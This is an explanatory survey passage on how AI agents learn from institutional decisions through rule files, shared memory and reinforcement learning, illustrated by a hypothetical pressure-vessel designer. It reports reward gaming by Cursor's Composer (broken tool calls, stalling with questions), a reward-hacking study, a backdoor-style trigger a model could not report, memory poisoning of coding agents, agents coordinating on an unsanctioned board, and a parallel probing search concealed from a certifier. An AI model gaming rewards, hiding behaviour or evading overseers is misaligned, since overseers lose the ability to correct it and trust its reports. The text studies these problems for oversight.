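People did much of the work that the other systems leave to a model. One rule required agents to close every resource of a certain type after use, and a later rule prohibited closing one kind of network connection because the framework manages it. The team noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the earlier rule. Aggarwal and Ghalaty consider human checking essential because agents treat the file as authoritative, so an incorrect rule would multiply mistakes. Their method also needs reviewers who write comments. If a board returned drawings without comments, engineers would have little to turn into rules.

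### Errors that survive deletion

When nobody checks the rules, a mistaken rule can produce evidence that seems to support it. Suppose the vessel designer wrongly concludes from one refusal that the board dislikes a new steel supplier. It returns to the old supplier for the next 30 tanks, and the board approves them all. A model that later searches the log for lessons will find 30 approvals with the old supplier and one refusal with the new one. It may then write the same rule again, with seemingly much stronger support. Deleting the original note before the search would not prevent this, because the 30 tanks would still be in the log.

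In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this loop "error reproduction". They compared memory designs on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three language models. After ten rounds of practice, agents that stored only records of past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average. Agents that stored only lessons drawn from those records succeeded on 49.0%, and agents that stored both succeeded on 49.3%.

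The design with the highest average success rate, 59.9%, was one Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence. It stores only records and outcomes. For each new task, it either shows the agent some relevant records or has a model write guidance from them, then discards that guidance after the task. When they changed it to keep the guidance for later tasks, success fell by 3.3 to 28 percentage points in all four settings they tried. The largest fall, from 54.7% to 26.7%, was for Llama 4 Scout on the household tasks.

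Storing lessons lowered success in these tests, but the cause is less certain. The evidence that mistaken lessons led to new ones is an association between earlier and later lessons. Stored guidance might also have lowered success just because it didn't suit the next task.

In DC-Bench, by contrast, stored rules did far better than raw records. One likely reason is that most of its lessons came from a person stating what was right, whereas the agents in Wang and colleagues' tests drew their own conclusions from success and failure. Each DC-Bench scenario also starts with an empty memory, so a bad rule cannot affect the records that later rules are drawn from. A system that learns from a board's unexplained verdicts over several years would be more like the agents that did worse with stored lessons.

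### Rules that go out of date

A rule that is correct when the system writes it can also become wrong later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an environment whose hidden rules change without notice. After those rules were completely reversed, a system that kept every lesson active in memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a system with no memory.

They give a condition for when memory is worse than none: *ξη* > *b*, where *ξ* is the probability that an outdated lesson comes up, *η* is the probability that the system follows it, and *b* is the gain in success from lessons that still hold. If an outdated lesson comes up in half of all tasks and the system follows it 80% of the time, the other lessons have to raise success by 40 percentage points to make up for it.

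Even a method that overwrote old lessons with new ones scored the same 21.0% after the reversal. It saved a lesson only after a success. A failure showed that the old lesson no longer worked but not what would, so the old lesson stayed in place until the system happened to find something better. Similarly, an applicant who is refused without reasons learns that the application failed but not what would succeed.

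TEPA, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, also counts failures against a lesson. It estimates the reliability of a lesson with *s* successes and *f* failures as

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

which is the same correction as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. TEPA withdraws a lesson if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if the success rate over recent results falls below 0.34 once there are at least three. After the reversal, it succeeded 95.0% of the time.

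For a well-established rule, the test that matters is the one on recent results. After 20 approvals in a row, a rule's estimated reliability is 21/22, or 0.95, and it would take 49 straight refusals to bring that below 0.3. A board that makes 12 decisions a year would take about four years to issue that many. If the system looks only at the last three results, two refusals are enough for it to discard the rule. But if the board refuses 20% of sound designs for unrelated reasons, any three decisions have about a 10% chance of including at least two refusals, which would make the system discard a good rule.

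The simulation was much simpler than a real institution. A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions. Each result also had a label showing which lesson it concerned, while a refusal letter has none. However, a language model given both an old rule and a newer one, with their dates, might work out which to follow.

### What an overseer can do with a written rule

People who supervise a system can read a written rule, unlike a change to its weights. PolicyBank's "key insight" entries amount to a list of places where the system has inferred that an organization departs from its own policy. Developers who had kept knowledge of institutions out of a system's training could search such a list for signs that the system had learned it anyway.

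They might still miss some of it, since a rule such as "use 9-millimetre walls" doesn't mention a board. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's finding about reasons gives developers a motive to leave reasons out of the agent's instructions, though they could store them separately for people to read. A rule's presence in the file also doesn't prove that the agent follows it.

To trace a rule, an overseer needs a link to the decision behind it. Entries in Aggarwal and Ghalaty's format include a scope, a reason, a date and the review comment that prompted the rule. An engineer who doubts a rule can look up the comment and check whether it still applies. TEPA keeps withdrawn lessons in an archive, where an overseer can see what the system used to rely on. It is harder to trace a particular design back to the rules that shaped it. Wang and colleagues attach to each record a list of the stored lessons the agent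 had retrieved at the time, but they point out that the list doesn't establish that those lessons influenced the agent.

An overseer can also delete a rule, but any later rules based on it will remain, as will the records of work done under it. Anti-Persistence removes the stored rules, but this gives an overseer less to inspect, because the agent's guidance exists only while it works on a task. Someone would have to log that guidance to read it, and remove or correct the underlying records to prevent the same mistake from recurring. In the vessel designer's case, those records are the approved designs of 30 tanks, which the manufacturer has good reasons to keep.

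## Weight updates: learning from outcomes without written notes

Developers can also use the manufacturer's files on approved and refused tanks as training data, adjusting the designer's weights so that it produces designs like the approved ones more often. The system then needs no notes, so neither a person nor a model has to put what it has learned into words.

The developers' software logs each design and the job it was for, and adds the board's decision when it arrives. It turns the decision into a number called a reward, such as +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. A training program uses the rewards to update the weights. The developers then put the new version to work, and the board's decisions on its designs form the next batch. Researchers call this reinforcement learning.

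### How one reviewer's preference enters the weights

A standard method, the policy gradient, changes the weights *θ* after each design as follows:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* · *R* · ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*)

Here *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) is the probability that the system produces design *a* for job *s*, *R* is the reward and *η* sets the size of the step. The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which small changes to the weights make that design more likely. An approval moves the weights in that direction, and a refusal moves them the opposite way.

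Suppose the vessel designer chooses only between a wall of 8 and one of 9 millimetres, and has a single weight *θ*. It chooses 9 millimetres with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), which starts at 20%. The gradient is 1 − *p* for a 9-millimetre design and −*p* for an 8-millimetre one. With *η* at 0.5, a refused 8-millimetre design changes *θ* by 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.2), or +0.1, and *p* rises to 22%. Another refusal raises it to 24%. If the system then produces a 9-millimetre wall and the board passes it, *p* rises to 31%. *p* would reach 90% after roughly 20 designs.

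Suppose two reviewers each check a random half of the vessels. One insists on 9 millimetres and the other approves both thicknesses. The lenient reviewer's approvals reinforce whatever the system submitted. When *p* is 20%, one design in five has the thicker wall and raises *θ* by 0.4, while the other four each lower it by 0.1, so these approvals cancel out on average. All the lasting change comes from the strict reviewer. The system drifts towards 9 millimetres on every vessel, including those the lenient reviewer checks, but takes about twice as long as it would if the strict reviewer checked them all. The training program never uses a rule about wall thickness or a record of who reviewed what.

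If the strict reviewer handled all the steam drums, a system with more weights could learn to thicken only those drums. An engineer might mistake that for knowledge about steam. A real model also has millions or billions of weights, and an update can change all of them slightly, so there would be no single number to look up.

### Cursor's training on accepted and rejected suggestions

The clearest example of this loop in a deployed product is from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. The performance figures below are the company's own.

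Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. In a simple example of the reward from *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

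GitHub Copilot, a rival product, reportedly had a separate filter in 2022 that scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. People can inspect a filter like that. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself, and Jain presumes that the model learned to represent the chance of acceptance somewhere inside it.

The policy-gradient formula assumes that the model's current version produced the outputs it is learning from, so Cursor needs new decisions from programmers after every update. Jain reports that releasing a new version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the gain seems to come from withholding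 suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

In March 2026, Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described similar training for Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error, so effects of this size are hard to judge.

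Cursor also disclosed two ways in which Composer exploited the reward. The training software originally threw out any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. (Cursor later reported reward exploitation in Composer 2.5 as well, but on synthetic tasks and not in training on user feedback.)

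Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit works like a bug report. But both exploits took advantage of how Cursor recorded and scored feedback, and users' judgement did not prevent them. If its log left out withdrawn designs, a vessel designer could similarly learn to withdraw any design that looked likely to fail.

Recording a rejection can also involve guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the Tab loop that logs a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Training therefore treats a programmer who stopped to answer the phone as having rejected the suggestion.

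Cursor's models learn from so many programmers that they mostly learn what programmers accept on average. The company is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would be closer to learning about an institution. Institutional decisions would still provide far less data. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, while a review board may make 12 decisions a year.

### Facts that no training example states

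A system that has learned to specify thicker walls may not be able to state the board's limit or use it in another task. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence that fine-tuned models (models given further training on new examples) can sometimes do these things. The researchers wanted to know whether a model can still learn a dangerous fact from indirect evidence after developers remove every statement of it from the training data.

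In one task, the researchers gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave only the distance or direction from the coded city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example identified the city. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, with none of the examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. It named the correct city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food, so it had connected the hidden fact with what it already knew.

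Four other tasks used coins, arithmetic functions, mixtures of functions, and logic puzzles. The coin task is the most like learning from a board's verdicts, because each example showed only the result of a flip. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave more probability to that figure than models trained on a 70% coin. Comparing these probabilities correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. A board that makes 12 decisions a year would take more than ten years to produce that many verdicts.

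GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on the examples. The comparison was biased towards training, because the researchers chose tasks to demonstrate learning from training and didn't let the model reason step by step about the prompt. Even after training, models had trouble stating more complicated functions, and they did poorly in absolute terms when the examples had no name to attach the hidden fact to. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to infer hidden facts from training examples in situations that matter for safety.

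Later work came closer to learning what a decider cares about. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 deciders, such as Macbeth shopping for an apartment. Each scored options on five features, with random weights that could favour small apartments as easily as large ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices by each decider, without showing the models the weights. McFadden estimated the same kind of weighted score for highway routes, but here the researchers knew the true weights.

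When the models chose between new options, the weights implied by their choices closely matched the true ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The models were less accurate when asked to state the weights they were using, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Untrained versions scored close to zero, so the trained models weren't just guessing from common sense. With 50 decisions per decider, a model could therefore learn priorities well enough to act on them, and could report them moderately well. But the deciders were perfectly consistent, and the examples named the decider and the relevant features, whereas a refused drawing might name neither.

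In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what such training changes inside a model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged. In many cases, the adapter mainly added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, pushing it towards a general concept such as caution. They suggest that the concept was already in the model and that training added a way to activate it.

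If that is right, training a domain-restricted system might produce only a habit of drawing thicker walls, because the system would have no concept of a cautious reviewer to activate. These experiments all used general-purpose models, so they can't settle the question.

The same study found that a model can learn a conditional habit without being able to report it. Gemma learned almost perfectly to take risks only when a trigger appeared in its instructions, but it did poorly on questions about whether it had such a trigger. An AI designer that learned to thicken only steam drums might also be unable to report it.

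### Sparse, late and misplaced credit

*TSRL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning usually needs far more interaction data than training on worked examples does, because its rewards are sparse and delayed. As with written lessons, a refusal without reasons doesn't show what would have been approved.

GRPO, a widely used method, avoids some of the noise by having a model attempt the same task several times and scoring each attempt against the group's average. This is hard to apply to institutional decisions because a review board is very unlikely to judge eight versions of the same tank. Also, if every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing, even though the failed attempts may contain useful evidence. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) proposes training a model on its own written reflections instead,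 since these can identify the decision that mattered, although they can also be wrong.

Late results are hard to learn from because the system keeps changing. If a tank leaks five years after the board approved it, developers will by then have replaced the version that designed it. They could train the current version on the leak, but Jackson and colleagues warn that learning from another version's outputs is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

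Credit can also go to the wrong feature, because the update applies one reward to the whole design. Approval makes the thick wall more likely, along with the long stress report and the typeface on the drawings. The effects of irrelevant features tend to average out over many varied designs, as the lenient reviewer's approvals did. A dozen designs may be too few for this, and no number is enough if every thick-walled design also has a long report.

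A reviewer may also reward the wrong thing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained against an automated judge with a planted bias, such as one towards answers that praise themselves. The judge's scores kept rising while an unbiased measure of quality levelled off or fell. Some of the affected models declined little on a general test. Similarly, a vessel designer could learn to please one reviewer, become worse at pleasing everyone else, and still do well in an ordinary engineering exam.

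### What new training erases

Training on new work can also damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An AI designer might learn a new board's habits but forget some of what it learned about an older board, or get worse at calculating the strength of a flange.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's older abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, when both methods did equally well on the new task. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can.

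Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a model in reinforcement learning practises on its own outputs. Suppose a board would accept walls of 9, 10 or 11 millimetres, and the designer already draws 9 now and then. Rewards change the system only slightly, by making those 9-millimetre designs more common. Training on an archive of approved 11-millimetre designs would move it much further from where it started. The researchers measured this change as the KL divergence, which is how much the new model's outputs on the new task differ from the old model's. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models, and 96% in a simpler test with images.

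Reinforcement learning can still cause a lot of forgetting, however. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained this way on a series of tasks forgot catastrophically. GRPO's built-in penalty for moving away from an earlier model didn't prevent this, and it made new tasks harder to learn. Training on a series of tasks is closer to the situation of a designer that deals with one institution after another.

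The losses can include safety training. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites evidence that training on successive tasks weakens a model's safety alignment and its ability to follow instructions. If developers had trained a system to stay within its technical field, years of updates on board decisions could weaken that restriction too.

### Weights compared with notes

It is still unclear which method learns more from the same decisions, though the differences for an overseer are easier to see. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to compare the methods, but its first release tested only systems that carry past experience in their context. The team plans to add weight updates later.

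Without notes to read, an overseer can look for a learned tendency by asking the model about it. Plunkett and colleagues raised the accuracy of their models' reports from about 0.5 to about 0.75 by training the models on correct reports about other deciders, but this requires cases where someone already knows the right answer. The overseer can also use a verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an overseer of the vessel designer might not know there was anything to find.

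Developers cannot delete a tendency in the weights as they would a note, because it has no separate entry. They can restore a version saved before the tendency formed, if they can work out when that was, but they lose everything the system has learned since. If they trained a separate adapter for each institution, they could remove just one, but they would also lose any useful information it held about that institution. In either case, further training on the same decisions could bring the tendency back, much as a system can recreate a deleted note from old records.

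Changed weights are active in every task, whereas a note has no effect if a search fails to find it. Changed weights can also interfere with later instructions. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model that had learned a rule almost perfectly through its weights became 18 percentage points worse at following a different rule given in its prompt. If a manufacturer told its designer about a new board policy, the designer might therefore follow it less reliably because of what it had learned earlier.

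The system can also keep a habit after the policy that produced it has changed. Suppose the strict reviewer retires and the board starts to accept 8-millimetre walls. Both thicknesses now earn the same reward, so their effects on *θ* cancel out on average, just as the lenient reviewer's approvals did. Training doesn't move the system back towards thinner walls, and it will probably keep adding the extra millimetre unless its developers include the cost of steel in the reward.

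## Pooling experience across copies

An AI system that designs pressure vessels may get only a handful of decisions a week on its own work. If its developer licenses the same system to 200 manufacturers, each copy could also learn from the decisions on all the other copies' work.

Instances can pool experience in three main ways. They can share a memory store, so that when one instance records a refusal at its firm, the others read the note before their next design. A background process can read many instances' session records together and write lessons for all of them. Or the developer can train one set of weights on outcomes from all the instances and send each instance the new version, as Cursor does with its code editor.

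A shared store contains only what some instance noticed and wrote down. If one order for steel plate takes nine days to clear, an instance has little reason to make a note of it, but a process that reads 50 order records could find that all the slow orders were above €10,000. Shared weights can pick up the pattern without any instance or process having to notice it or put it into words.

### How much time pooling saves

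In the example of the certifier with 100 possible minimum safety margins, an instance that can't choose what to submit needs 153 decisions to learn the rule fairly reliably. At five submissions a week, one instance takes about 31 weeks to collect that many. Two hundred instances receive 1,000 decisions a week between them, so they have 153 in about a day.

Pooling shortens only the time it takes to collect decisions. If the certifier spends six weeks on every design, the pool still waits six weeks for its first decision, while the single instance needs about 37 weeks in total. The institution also has to decide enough cases. A review board that makes 12 decisions a year will still make 12, no matter how many instances submit designs.

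Instances that pool many decisions also have less need to choose which designs they submit. To know the exact minimum margin, a system must have seen one design pass at that margin and another fail a percentage point below it. If customers' jobs produce designs with margins spread evenly from 1% to 100%, the chance of having seen both is about 62% after 153 decisions. It rises to 99.99% after the pool's first 1,000, with every instance doing only its ordinary work.

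### Searching in parallel

When instances can choose what to submit, pooling can also save time. An instance that searches by halving the range has to wait for each answer before choosing its next design, so its seven submissions take seven months if each round takes a month. Ninety-nine instances could instead finish the search in one round by each submitting a design with a different margin, covering every whole percentage from 1% to 99%. The minimum is the lowest margin that passes, or 100% if none does.

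Fewer than 99 instances can still save most of the time. With *k* instances, each round divides the remaining range into *k* + 1 parts. Nine instances could therefore try 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then test the nine margins that separate the ten remaining candidates.

| Instances | Rounds | Submissions | Refusals if the minimum is 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 36 |

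The parallel search is wasteful, but it spreads the waste across many firms. A single firm would probably object if four of its seven designs were refused. If 99 firms submit one design each, 36 get one refusal each, and no firm has much reason to suspect a search, though the certifier might if it received 99 nearly identical tank designs on the same day.

### Whether the evidence adds up

These figures assume that every instance faces the same rule. This assumption is reasonable for a certifier that applies one code nationwide, but much less so for the 200 firms' own review boards.

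The decisions also have to be separate evidence, and copies of one system tend to produce similar designs. A standard statistical correction shows how much this can matter. When estimating an approval rate, *n* decisions with an average correlation of *ρ* between them are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, the pool's 1,000 weekly decisions are worth about 20, and adding more instances could never raise the figure above 20.

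### Inferring a rule from other applicants' results

*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) formally models people who pool experience in this way. In one example, loan applicants who can't see the bank's scoring rule try to work it out from their friends' applications.

In the model, each applicant has a list of numerical features *x*, and the bank scores every applicant by *w* · *x*, a weighted sum that uses the same weights *w* for all. Applicants are divided into groups, and the first in each group apply without changing their features. Later applicants estimate the weights by least squares from the features and scores of their group's earlier members, then change their own features as far as the expected gain in score justifies the effort.

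A group of instances can learn only the part of the scoring rule that it can infer from differences between its members. Its estimate of the weights is Π*w*, where Π is the projection onto the directions in which the group's features vary. Suppose a certifier scores tanks on wall thickness, weld inspection and paperwork, and a group of instances works for firms that all use the same paperwork. These instances can't learn how paperwork affects the score, however many scores they pool. Applicants in the model are cautious, so they treat an unknown weight as zero and don't try to improve that feature.

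So variety in the pooled records matters more than their number. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an applicant's true quality depends on three features with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn only about features 1 and 3, and the other only about features 2 and 3. The bank wants applicants to improve as much as possible, and changes take everyone the same effort. If the bank uses the true weights as its scoring rule, total improvement is 1.11. If it weights all three features equally, total improvement rises to 1.15, because both groups respond to feature 3, even though that feature matters least. The paper doesn't consider the groups sharing their records, but by the same formulas, both would then learn the whole rule, the true weights would become the best ones to use, and total improvement would be 2.

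Bechavod and colleagues' main result is that a bank can make one group worse even with this generous aim. Their abstract example can be applied to tanks. Suppose quality depends on weld inspection and not on the length of the stress report. Firms in group A divide a fixed number of hours between the two, so in their records more time on one always means less on the other. In group B, only report length varies, and writing a longer report tends to prompt more inspection. The rule that maximizes total improvement penalizes long reports, which pushes group A towards inspection. Group B responds by shortening its reports, and so it inspects less too. With the example's numbers, group A gains about 13 times as much as group B loses.

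This can't happen if the groups' costs of changing their features are proportional to each other. Differences in information alone therefore can't make a group worse off, though they can make it improve much less than another group. Bechavod and colleagues simulated their model on two public datasets, with equal costs for everyone. The gap in improvement between groups ranged from 0.05, when they split Taiwanese credit clients by education, to 0.66, when they split the people in the other dataset by country.

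The model assumes that applicants know the rule is a weighted sum and see exact scores, but a review board usually returns only a verdict. Its rule may not be a weighted sum, either. For example, a board might want thicker walls only on truck-mounted tanks. Few institutions set their rules mainly to help applicants improve, but Bechavod and colleagues also consider a bank that cares only about accurate predictions. If every applicant knows the whole rule, the most accurate rule harms no group. They think this gives even a mostly self-interested bank a reason to be more open.

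### Shared stores in commercial products

Companies now sell or give away software for pooling agents' experience. They describe its purpose in some detail but have published much less evidence of how well it works.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text files that a developer attaches to an agent's session. Many sessions can use the same store, and each can read what the others write. The developer can give a session read-only access or let it write as well. An organization might keep carefully checked notes in a store that most agents can only read, and give each agent a separate store for its own working notes. A session can have up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 files.

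Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes customers on the benefits. The Japanese company Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, reports 30% faster verification. These are the customers' own figures for memory as a whole. An agent that reads only its own old notes would also make fewer repeat mistakes, so the figures don't show how much sharing notes across copies added.

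Tencent's Team Memory, released in August 2026, lets a team's agents share past conversations, documents, maps of computer code, and "skills", which are procedures distilled from completed work. In an example from *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (Tencent Cloud, 2026), colleagues review a developer's troubleshooting skill and then share it with other people and agents. The announcement gives no measurements of the effect of sharing. Tencent has reported that accuracy on its own benchmark rose from 48% to 76%, but that increase came from adding a profile of an individual user (Kerner, *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, 2026).

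Microsoft has tested a related feature that turns agents' successful work into written procedures. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* reports that Microsoft found an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks.

### Merging records in the background

In May 2026 Anthropic launched a preview of "dreaming", a process that reviews past sessions and reorganizes what agents have stored. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that dreaming finds patterns a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes and preferences across a team.

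According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run takes one memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts. It produces a separate store, with duplicates merged and new lessons added, and leaves the original unchanged. According to ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026), a summary of a talk by Anthropic staff, one agent sends others to read the transcripts in parallel, then decides which patterns are common enough to justify a change. It attaches examples and a count to each proposed change so that a person can check it. Developers can also let the process update memory without review.

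The limit of 100 transcripts per run makes rare events harder to detect. If each submission had its own session, the 200 vessel designers' transcripts would take ten runs a week to process. A fault that occurs once in 200 submissions would appear about five times in the week's records, but on average only once in every two runs. To connect the cases, the process would have to record a single odd result in one run and recognize the same fault in a later one.

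The main performance figure for dreaming comes from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Its completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests, but Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate. The lessons Anthropic mentions are about file types and software tools, and these are easier to check than lessons about a regulator's priorities.

### Practising on old records

Past records can also serve as a practice environment, as they do in *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led project on agents that search for better computer programs and mathematical constructions.

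An agent in their system makes an attempt, and an automatic test scores it. A separate piece of code, the exploration policy, decides which attempts to build on, how many to run at once and when to stop. The system saves every attempt and its score in a branching record. Another agent then rewrites the exploration policy, leaving the underlying model unchanged, and tests each version on the saved records. If a new version picks an attempt that an earlier search already built on, the system looks up the result instead of running it again. The version with the best average score across all the records directs the next real search.

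On one task, writing fast code for a graphics chip, Dream-RSI scored 1.90 when it practised on all its past records and 1.59 when it used only the latest one. The longer history therefore seems to help, but that run also made 786 calls to the agent instead of 430, so part of the gain may come from more searching. When the researchers turned past results into written advice and put it in the agent's instructions, the final score fell. (Stored lessons also did worse than raw records in Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's tests.)

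Zheng and colleagues also report using up to 162 times fewer calls than SimpleTES on a statistics problem, though SimpleTES used a different model. With a fixed policy, their search took 550 calls, already 93 times fewer than SimpleTES. Learning from old records, with the same Google model, reduced this to 317. The resulting program was faster on average, but slower on five of the six test datasets.

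A vessel designer could similarly use 1,000 past cases to test a strategy of trimming the safety margin after each approval before submitting anything for certification. But replay can return only results that are in the record. If nobody has submitted a thin wall with a new supplier's plate, the record doesn't contain the board's answer. An answer from three years ago may also no longer hold. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem because their automatic tests apply the same standard every time. Their records also came from successive rounds of one search, so the experiment doesn't show what separate copies would gain from each other's records.

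None of these companies appears to have published the most direct test of pooling, which is to give the same agents the same work, first with private memories and then with a shared one.

### How a wrong lesson spreads

If one vessel designer wrongly concludes that boards dislike a new steel supplier, the mistake affects about five designs a week, but about 1,000 if it is saved in a store that all 200 instances read. In the talk that ZenML summarizes, Anthropic's staff described the same danger of an agent writing something false into organization-wide memory and spreading failures to every agent that reads it.

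Readers raised this problem within hours of Team Memory's launch. Kerner found that Tencent's documentation covers who owns a note and which version is current, but describes no process for correcting a fact that other agents have already used, or for resolving conflicts between two agents' memories. Anthropic's software records which session made each change, and a developer can restore an earlier version of a note by hand, but this doesn't correct the designs that went out while the note was wrong.

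Sharing a mistaken lesson can also prevent the instances from gathering evidence against it. If one instance keeps its note about the supplier private, only one firm stops using the supplier, and the other 199 keep submitting designs that show the note is wrong. If every instance reads the note, no firm submits those designs. The developer could prevent this by withholding each new lesson from ten instances for a week and comparing the 50 decisions they receive with those the other instances receive, a test that one instance working alone couldn't run.

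Someone might plant a false lesson deliberately. *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study described by Shivam, tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers had difficulty getting the agents to write malicious instructions into their own memory by showing them untrusted material, but once such instructions were there, they could affect later sessions. If instances share a memory store, an attacker would need to succeed with only one to reach them all.

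### When local rules become general ones

Pooling can also turn a correct local lesson into a wrong general one. Suppose board A requires 9-millimetre walls, board B requires 11, and neither note includes the board's name. Anthropic's dreaming process replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, so it might keep only the more recent figure, which is wrong for one of the boards. Developers can instruct the process to preserve certain content, but they would need to know that the two figures came from different institutions. The developers of a domain-restricted system may have left out the labels that would show this.

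Shared weights can have the same effect, because lenient boards' approvals cancel out on average, as the lenient reviewer's did. If one board in ten insists on 9 millimetres and the rest accept 8, training on pooled results still pushes every firm's designs towards 9. The drift per design is a tenth of what it would be if every board were strict, but the pool supplies 200 times as many designs. A model could learn to treat the firms differently only if its input distinguished them.

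A system that knows which board made each decision can combine local and pooled evidence. Suppose boards in general pass 70% of designs that use a new supplier's plate, but one board has passed only 3 out of 12. A standard formula, which insurers use to set premiums, gives the local record a weight of

*n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²)

where *n* is the number of local decisions, *σ*² is the variance of a single decision (here 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21) and *τ*² is the variance of approval rates between boards. If those rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *τ*² is 0.01 and the local record gets a weight of 12/33, or 0.36. The estimate for this board is then 54%, well above its own 25%. After 100 local decisions, the weight would rise to 0.83.

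The developer could also store each institution's lessons separately, which would protect local rules and limit how much any one instance knows. But separation can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board from separate sandboxes.

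## How much current systems learn from experience

If an AI vessel designer's approval rate rises from 60% in spring to 80% in autumn, the system may have learned nothing from the board's decisions. Customers may have ordered simpler tanks, the board may have become more lenient, or the developers may have installed a better model. A falling rate wouldn't rule out learning either, because the jobs may have become harder. To separate learning from these causes, researchers run the same system twice on the same tasks, once with its experience and once without it.

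### Gain and normalized gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turn this comparison into a score. For each task *t*, the gain is

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ(stateful) − *r*ₜ(stateless)

where *r* is the reward, or score. For the stateless run, the researchers reset the system before every task. Since some systems have more room to improve than others, they also calculate

normalized gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

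Suppose a design earns 1 if the board approves it and 0 if not. Designer A averages 0.70 with its records and 0.67 without them. It gains 0.03, which is 9% of the 0.33 it could have gained. Designer B averages 0.50 with its records and 0.30 without them, so it gains 0.20, or 29% of a possible 0.70. B has learned much more from its records, although A still has the higher average.

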